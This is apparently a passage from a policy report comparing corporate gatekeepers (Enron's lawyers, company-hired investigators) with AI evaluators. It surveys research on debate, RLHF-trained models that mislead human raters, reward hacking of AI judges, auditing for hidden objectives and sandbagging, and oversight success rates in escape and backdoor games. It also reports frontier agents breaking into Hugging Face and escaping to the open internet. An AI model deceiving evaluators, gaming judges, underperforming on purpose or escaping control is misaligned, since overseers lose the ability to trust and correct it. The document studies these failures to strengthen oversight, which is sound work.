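Koniak argues that the lawyers behaved as they did because they had virtually no reason to fear prosecution, SEC action or discipline by the state bar, and when a client collapsed they returned at most a token share of their fees. The Lincoln settlements show that this was not always true, but investors could no longer sue those who merely helped with a fraud, so a law firm was safer if it stayed out of public view. Kirkland & Ellis represented many of the Enron-related partnerships. In December 2002 a judge dismissed the shareholders' claims against the firm because it had made no public statements, even though the allegations might indicate serious conflicts of interest. She let the claims against Vinson & Elkins proceed.

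The law professor Donald Langevoort argued in 1993 that lawyers may fail to notice a client's fraud because they have come to believe the client. A lawyer who starts out thinking her client is honest tends to interpret later clues to fit that belief. Once she has vouched for the client's honesty, doubting it also means admitting she made a mistake. Moore and colleagues found that agents believed their own biased valuations, which supports this explanation.

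The Vinson & Elkins report supports both explanations. Hendrick may have believed what he heard, because he wrote down that Fastow's partnership had its money back, and a lawyer who wanted to hide that would be unlikely to record it. Incentives better explain why the firm accepted such narrow limits from a valuable client.

The threat of a lawsuit may deter a lawyer who knows about a fraud, but it has much less effect on one who believes there is no fraud. An investigator with no prior ties to the client would help in either case, as KPMG's special audit did at Wirecard.

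### Reporting up the ladder

The SEC tried to make lawyers act against clients' fraud long before Enron. In 1981 it ruled that a lawyer who knows of a client's continuing and substantial violations must take prompt steps to end them, which might include going to the board. The American Bar Association objected, and in 1982 the SEC's general counsel indicated that the SEC would generally discipline lawyers only after a court had found that they broke securities law. Fisch and Rosen report that this virtually ended such cases. When 41 law professors asked for a reporting rule after Enron, the SEC still preferred to leave the matter to state bars.

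In Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress told the SEC to make lawyers report evidence of a material violation "up the ladder". A lawyer must first tell the company's chief legal officer or chief executive. If they don't respond appropriately, she must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. She does not have to tell anyone outside the company. The SEC proposed moving toward outside reporting but never adopted the proposal.

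*"Minimum Standards" for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) reports that by June 2022, more than 19 years after adopting the rule, the SEC had never brought a case under it. Lawyers may sometimes obey the rule unnoticed, since a successful report inside a company leaves no public trace, but they have had little reason to fear punishment for ignoring it. *SEC's Lee Envisions New Era Of Accountability For Attorneys* (Seal, 2022) reports that Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, called for tougher oversight to stop what she saw as a "race to the bottom" in which lawyers give advice that pleases executives.

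The rule would probably have added little to Watkins's warning, which had already reached Enron's chairman and general counsel. The board had twice waived the company's code of ethics so that Fastow could run the partnerships. Reporting up the ladder works only if it reaches someone who doesn't already know about the problem and would act on it. The rule might have helped earlier, when Enron's lawyers faulted some of its deals without pressing their objections, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Koniak cites.

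Fisch and Rosen object to making lawyers gatekeepers at all. They expect managers who fear being reported to tell their lawyers less, which would make the legal advice worse and leave the board no better informed. If they are right, the rule could turn a captured gatekeeper into an outmatched one, who knows too little to act as a check. They would instead give directors and senior managers duties that lead them to demand better information from their lawyers. Lawyers could then ask awkward questions without going against the client's wishes.

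### Investigators whom the client hires

Companies now pay large sums for outside scrutiny, but Eckstein and Shapira doubt that managers want it to be thorough. Prosecutors treat a company more leniently if it hires an outside law firm to investigate its own wrongdoing, and courts give directors credit for relying on experts. Managers therefore want a firm that outsiders consider rigorous but that will not blame the company's leaders. Eckstein and Shapira call the result plausible deniability, because managers can say they relied on a respected firm while the firm can say it relied on what the managers told it.

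One example is L Brands, the owner of Victoria's Secret. After journalists exposed sexual misconduct there, the company hired a prominent law firm to investigate. Shareholders later alleged that the firm had a conflict of interest and never contacted many of the alleged victims. L Brands settled by committing $90 million to preventive measures, and top executives lost their jobs, but the law firm faced few consequences. Because of the settlement, the allegations against the firm were never tested in court.

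Several legal doctrines protect such advisers. Whatever the claim, plaintiffs must in practice show early in the case that the adviser acted in bad faith. This requires internal documents, which shareholders usually can't get. The managers who have the documents rarely want to sue, partly because the adviser knows their secrets. If the company sues anyway, the doctrine of *in pari delicto* can defeat its claim because the law attributes the managers' wrongdoing to the company.

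Eckstein and Shapira would let shareholders inspect documents about the adviser's work and make leniency for the company depend on the adviser facing liability or at least disclosure. They would cap damages so that advisers don't become too cautious. They admit they cannot measure how common misconduct is among advisers. Their cases show that advisers escape scrutiny after failures, but not that advisers usually cause those failures.

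Their findings are also a problem for Fisch and Rosen's proposal. Directors under pressure to show that they asked questions may buy a reassuring answer. New duties for directors would help more if courts stopped giving credit for advice from a firm when managers had restricted the scope of its work.

### When an AI evaluator also gives advice

An AI evaluator can end up in the lawyer's position by helping a developer design safeguards and then judging whether they work, or by agreeing to keep its findings confidential.

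Suppose the hospital's certifier advises the developer to have the payments agent phone a supplier whenever an invoice shows new bank details. If the certifier later tests the agent, it will be judging its own advice. It may not notice that a fraudster can put a false phone number on the same invoice, and if it does notice, it has to admit that its advice was poor. The advice may still have made the agent safer, so developers should be free to seek such help, but a different firm should certify the agent.

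Confidentiality is a problem even if the certifier gave no advice. If the certifier finds that the agent pays fraudsters and the developer refuses to fix this, it can withhold its certificate but cannot tell the hospital why. Restrictions on what evaluators may publish can put them in the same position as the Jones Day lawyer who walked past the bond advertisement.

Lawyers have a better reason for secrecy than evaluators do, because people accused of wrongdoing need someone on their side. An evaluator doesn't need to fill that role, since a developer can hire its own lawyers. Fisch and Rosen's worry about information still applies, because a developer that fears exposure may show an evaluator less. The developer and evaluator could therefore agree before testing to keep trade secrets and details useful to attackers confidential, but to tell the hospital about any serious flaw left unfixed,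 any test the developer refused to allow and any limit it placed on the inquiry. Vinson & Elkins recorded the limits on its inquiry but sent the report to the general counsel who had agreed to them.

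## Experiments on checking AI systems more capable than the checker

A certifier that is free to tell the hospital everything it finds may still find nothing. The studies of auditors and advisers didn't test this, but AI researchers have run experiments in which an honest checker faces a system that knows more or is better at the task. They call the search for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system "scalable oversight". To grade the checkers, the researchers use questions whose answers they already know, or plant a fault and see who finds it.

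### Non-experts who judge a debate

A non-expert can sometimes get good answers just by questioning the AI. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered difficult questions substantially better than either they or the assistant did alone. But the assistant was not arguing for a particular answer, as a system that speaks for its developer might.

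Debate is a method for checking AI systems that are more capable than the checker. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who lacks the facts chooses between them. Each debater wins by exposing the other's errors, so the judge has to recognise a good objection but doesn't have to come up with it. The method relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

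Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. The debaters argued for three rounds, and a program checked whether their quotations from the story were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

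| Judge | Correct without help | Correct with one adviser | Correct after a debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges chose between two answers, so guessing would score 50%. AI judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made the lone adviser more persuasive.

These judges were non-experts only because they had not read the story, which they would have understood. They could also rely on the checked quotations, since a debater could leave out a passage but not forge one. A hospital board could benefit in the same way from a debate about what an invoice says, but probably less from one about whether the developer trained the agent properly.

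Judges in real disputes may also start with mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a lone adviser left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). But when a judge began with the right answer and the lone adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge gave it up about half the time, and a board that hears only from the developer faces a similar risk.

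The largest recent study with human judges had less encouraging results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the participants held a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected many people's judgments and raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but that is not much better than a coin toss. A lone adviser again made no significant difference. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

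Debate beat the lone adviser in all three studies, so a non-expert who must rely on AI advice should want to hear an opposing adviser too. But judges in the most successful experiment were still wrong about one time in eight, and judges in the newest experiment were wrong more than four times in ten. People did best in the study where a program checked the quotations, although the studies also differed in their topics, models and judges.

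The results for AI judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate improved the accuracy of one recent model from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most of the others showed no significant change. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. The study tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer and another criticised it. In three of the pairings, the criticism helped, and judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

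Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This suggests that a hospital could cheaply try paying a second firm to write one critique of the certifier's report. The firm would have to be good at finding errors, and someone at the hospital would have to follow up its objections, for example by opening the invoice that the firm says the agent got wrong.

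### When training targets the judge

None of these researchers trained their AI systems on the human judges' verdicts, but developers often train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied models trained to win human approval on question-answering and programming tasks. The training made their answers more convincing but not more correct, because the models learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, these models had no incentive to explain themselves well, so evaluators tended to mark correct answers as "unsure".

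A certifier could become outmatched in this way even if nobody means to deceive it. A developer that keeps adjusting the payments agent until the certifier is satisfied may produce an agent that is good at satisfying the certifier, much as banks fitted their pools of loans to the rating agencies' models.

Later work found that adding a critic partly remedies this problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge that set its reward. They knew the correct answers but did not use them in training. During training, the judge's scores rose while the model's accuracy fell. When they added a critic that argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for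 a model trained on the correct answers.

That gain is small, but the model trained with a critic also kept its accuracy as training continued. This matters because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a difficult point. They think debate training will probably lead to an exploited judge unless somebody restricts the players. They could tell that their restriction worked because mathematics problems have known answers. A certifier running a similar contest over a hospital's payments would have few known answers to test it against.

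### Finding faults that researchers planted

An auditor has to work out what might be wrong, whereas a judge in a debate already knows the question. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a planted fault and did not tell them what the fault was.

The fault concerned reward models, AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers taught the chatbot that reward models have 52 odd preferences, all invented, including one for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained it to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, and not to admit this. It would add chocolate to a dish where chocolate made no sense, and give a vague culinary reason if asked why.

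| Team | Access | Found the hidden objective? | Researcher-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The model's internals and its training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | The model's internals and its training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but it used only the training data and the model's answers | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | The model's answers only | No | More than 70 |

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the experiment, says that access to the training data "proved crucial". Team 3 succeeded without looking inside the model, because it found documents in the data that described the reward models' supposed preferences. Team 4 had only the access that Marks and colleagues expected an outside auditor to have, which did not include the training data, and it identified less than 15% of the related behaviours.

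Anthropic also warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, which differed in size and experience. A more important reason for caution is that the training data contained a written explanation of the fault. Only one document in 10,000 discussed it, but a team that found one had nearly identified the fault. If the hospital's agent has learned to favour certain suppliers, its training data may contain no such explanation.

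A larger set of tests suggests that such written explanations make an audit easier. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. An AI investigator questioned each model and made up to ten guesses about what was wrong. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% with the best extra tool, in which another model wrote many varied prompts. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but did far worse on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Tools for examining a model's internals helped less than the best tools for questioning it.

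The investigator was a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that turned up the right evidence didn't always help, because the investigator sometimes used them too little or failed to see what the evidence meant. A certifier with generous access could fail for the same reasons.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether auditors could spot models that hide their abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), the auditors received five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, and the other three were harmless but behaved oddly. After 160 person-hours, which included work on the models' internals, the auditors had classified one model correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got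 two right, which is slightly worse than guessing. The extra access exposed the underperforming model they had missed, but they still accused all three harmless ones.

False alarms also do harm. A certifier that rejects sound agents drives away careful developers, and a hospital that has seen several false alarms may ignore a real one. But the people who built these models were trying to fool the auditors, and faults that arise by accident may be easier to find.

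Even with a sound method, a good result may not carry over to ordinary use, because models can sometimes recognise a test.

AI assistance helps human auditors, but unevenly. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors tried to provoke failures in an AI system. Their average success rate rose from 4.0% without AI assistance to 14.2% with it, but 35 of them provoked no failures either way. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 human auditors AI help and full records of research projects. The auditors distinguished sound projects from deliberately flawed ones little better than chance. They fully identified 17% of the planted flaws, compared with 32% for the best AI auditor.

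Access therefore decided the outcome when the fault had left a trace that auditors could understand, but auditors with a great deal of access still failed when it hadn't. A regulator could remove one cause of failure by guaranteeing certifiers access to training data, but certifiers could still miss faults.

### When the gap in capability grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how the chance of successful oversight changes as the checked system becomes more capable than its checker, whereas the audits above compare checkers with different tools. AI models of varying strength played four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to maintain it.

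They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. The ratings came from a website where people compare two models' answers. A gap of 400 points means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. From the results of the games, Engels and colleagues calculated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of that size:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Success at a 400-point gap | Why real cases may differ |
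| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% | Real debaters might cooperate to fool the judge |
| Mafia, a party game | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% | The researchers tried only one size of game |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | The faults were simple, and often obvious to people |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% | The players only described their actions, and another model decided what happened |

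All four rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger still.

The calculation allows for oversight in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of three steps works 80% of the time, the chain works about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A hospital would have to multiply success rates in the same way if it used one AI system to check the agent and another to check the checker.

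Debate did best partly because better judges made fewer mistakes and more capable debaters gained no advantage over the judge. In the programming game, attackers gained more from extra ability than overseers did, but this was because stronger attackers more often produced a fault that worked, not because they hid it better. The low figure for code is therefore weaker evidence that the overseers were outmatched than it first appears.

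The percentages come from curves that Engels and colleagues fitted to games between 2025-era models, so they are not forecasts for any real certifier. The differences between tasks are more useful, because they show that an overseer's chance of success depends heavily on the task. A certifier that handles one kind of check well may be very bad at another.

### Why a second AI checker may add little

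Adding a second AI checker may not make up for a hospital's weak first one, because AI models are often wrong about the same things. If two checkers each miss 10% of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of flaws will get past both. More will get past if the checkers tend to miss the same flaws.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models share their mistakes. For yes-or-no judgements, their measure reduces to a simple formula:

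similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated checkers that are each right 90% of the time would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If their similarity is 0.5, they agree 91% of the time. Both then miss the same flaw 5.5% of the time, compared with 10% for one checker alone and 1% for two unrelated checkers. If their similarity is 1, the second checker catches no flaws that the first one missed.

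Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. Across nine judges, the average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but the correlation remained significant for every judge after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a judge from the Qwen family of models marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of the answers from a larger model by another developer. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which needed no judge, the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%.

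This differs from collusion because it doesn't require the checker to have a goal. The checker may accept a mistake because it would have made the same one. Buying the checker from a different developer helps only if the two models make different mistakes, which the hospital would have to test. The study's models date from 2024, so its exact figures may be out of date.

Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion improved the accuracy of the mixed panels but not of the identical ones. Even so, enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference to its final accuracy. A certifier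 that advertises a panel of AI reviewers should therefore say how different the reviewers are and whether each one votes before hearing from the others.

### Checks that do not depend on trusting the checker

Some evidence is good no matter who supplies it. If an AI system claims that two large numbers multiply to give a third, anyone with a calculator can check the claim, even if the system is dishonest or much cleverer than they are.

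*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tries to extend this idea to conversations with an AI system. The user accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most one half and the checks are independent, a false claim has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing ten in a row. The system's answers can affect which question comes next, so the limit has to hold for each check regardless of what was said before it. The method also requires a few human judgements to be correct.

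The hospital could check its payments more simply by having its treasurer examine a random sample. The agent would first hand over a fixed record of 10,000 payments, and the hospital would then choose 300 at random. If 1% of all the payments are wrong, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The agent cannot know which payments will be chosen when it hands over the record, and nobody has to trust the agent. But the treasurer must be able to recognise a bad payment, and if only one of the 10,000 is fraudulent, the sample has just a 3% chance of including it.

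A machine-checked proof covers every case instead of a sample. Its author writes it in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. This check is mechanical, even if finding the proof takes great skill. A captured or careless author cannot get a false step past a sound proof checker, so the hospital would not need to know who wrote the proof.

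Such proofs have traditionally been too expensive for most software. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. If a very capable AI system could write them cheaply, people could rely on its work without being able to do it themselves.

Someone must still judge whether the proved property is the one that matters. For example, a proof may show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but not that its results are correct or that larger inputs are safe. A reader who sees only the words "formally verified" could easily assume both.

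A developer might prove that the hospital's payment software never sends more than £5,000 without a second signature. Even if the proof were flawless, the agent could still pay a fraudster £20,000 in four instalments. If the developer then proved that the total sent to any one account stays below a limit, the fraudster could use several accounts. The hospital wants the agent to pay only genuine invoices, but nobody knows how to define "genuine invoice" in a way that a proof checker could use. Proofs are therefore better suited to the ordinary software that limits what the agent can do than to the agent's judgement.

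Someone still has to be trusted to choose the property. The developer can read the formal statement but has a commercial reason to pick something easy to prove. The treasurer knows how suppliers get cheated, but she would need a gatekeeper to translate the statement into plain language and point out what it leaves out. That is a much smaller job than auditing the whole agent. The statement may be only a page long, so the hospital could afford to have two rival firms do it separately.

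## Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

The hospital sees only the finished payments agent. The company that trained the underlying model also knows how the model behaved during training and what happened when staff used it internally. Some outside organisations now see part of this information at frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable of the day. These evaluators usually publish findings rather than grant or refuse a certificate. The people who rely on them are mainly legislators, journalists and the public.

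### Why evaluators moved inside the companies

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of abilities such as hacking and deception. Anthropic works with government testers, who bring expertise in national security. METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

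Until recently, outsiders often got a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because the company may already have been using the model internally for a long time, much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors the model, and the model may recognise a test. Apollo Research is an evaluator and would gain from wider access, but it has a good example. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were at a much earlier stage of development, so a test of the finished product could not have caught them.

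Evaluators do not seem to have discovered that break-in or the later escapes. METR's dated list of its work includes July advice on how outsiders could investigate such incidents and September Senate testimony about the Hugging Face case, but no escape that METR discovered. It is harder to tell whether the company or the victim noticed first. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but could have learned of it from its own monitoring or from Hugging Face.

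According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), new cases of agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two from late August. The report links to TechCrunch stories about OpenAI agents that reached the open internet without the company's knowledge, and others that posted 53 user images there, also without its knowledge. OpenAI so missed these agents while they were active, though it may have been the first to find the traces.

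Outsiders have had more success at finding gaps in the monitoring that should catch such agents. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October, it reported that one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee had carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and got similar results.

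In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made the same promise.

### What each evaluator may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outside evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It started with METR. Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues, and compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks.

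OpenAI took on Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research describes its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length from the others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

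| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Its own reports; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
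| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions of the model, test results and monitoring records from that run | Its own reports, subject to redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | A handful of models, including their written reasoning, and selected tests | A report on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |
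| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internals | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic can redact, among other things, customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. Сизов quotes the company as saying that METR may tell the public whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

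OpenAI's terms give assessors less access than Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

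Under another rule, Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This formal confirmation comes from the company under examination, unlike in a financial audit, where the auditor confirms a bank balance with the bank.

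Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear Transluce's complaints about access. The committee will therefore be the only outside reader of some of the most important findings, and their usefulness will depend largely on whether its members understand them and act.

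Neither Transluce's published terms nor METR's right to publish lets an evaluator stop a release, so these evaluators are weak gatekeepers. Their main sanction is publicity, which makes the rules on redaction especially important.

### How METR assessed Anthropic's research

METR's largest test of these arrangements concerned how much AI is speeding up AI research. NPR describes the worry that companies are getting close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems autonomously build more powerful ones. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it.

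METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on this subject in a review of the company's February 2026 risk report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but did not think the report supported that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

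In August, Anthropic published another risk report, saying that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and judged that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two.

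METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the METR team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

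METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence that it could publish was an index that combines many test scores:

| How METR measured the pace | Pace compared with the earlier period |
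| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

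METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

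Readers can therefore see how much evidence is missing but can't judge whether it supports METR's conclusion. METR noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In economists' terms, METR received at least some hard information, which it could check against other records and interviews. Most of this reached the public as soft information, which readers can't check, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

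Other outside assessments at AI companies may not lose their evidence to redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The pilot asked whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Evidence on how to speed up research is much more useful to a competitor than evidence on that question.

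The terms may also have differed. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The categories it announced in October, two months into METR's work, were narrower. Future reports will show whether the change makes a difference. It may not, because "model architecture" could still cover a lot.

### Did METR's findings change what Anthropic said?

In a second report published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private August report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

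Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and interpreted METR's report and Anthropic's policy to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). She did not present this as METR's official finding.

On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 (the document a US company files before selling shares to the public) that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

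The order of events does not prove that METR forced the admission. Anthropic already had all the internal data that it gave METR, and in August it had privately considered a factor of two plausible. Its policy counts expected acceleration, so new forecasts could have led it to the same statement without METR. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons not to omit facts that matter to investors.

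METR may have had an influence, because Anthropic would have found it awkward to repeat the August wording after METR had publicly disputed it. KPMG's report similarly made it difficult for EY to accept Wirecard's documents again. Drafts of the filing might settle the question if they showed when Anthropic first wrote the sentence and who asked for it.

METR deserves clearer credit for telling the public that the August report had understated the acceleration. Outsiders with only the public version could not have compared it with the private one. Anthropic also deserves some credit for giving METR the private version and letting it publish the criticism.

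### Whether the evaluators are independent

METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. These evaluators therefore have less reason than Andersen or the rating agencies to worry about losing a client's fees.

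Developers can still cut off outside evaluators' access to unreleased models. Evaluators can't do their job without that access, so they could soften a report to keep it. According to Anthropic, independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on Anthropic for data, tools and permission to enter the building, so it meets the second condition only if that reliance does not count as operational dependence.

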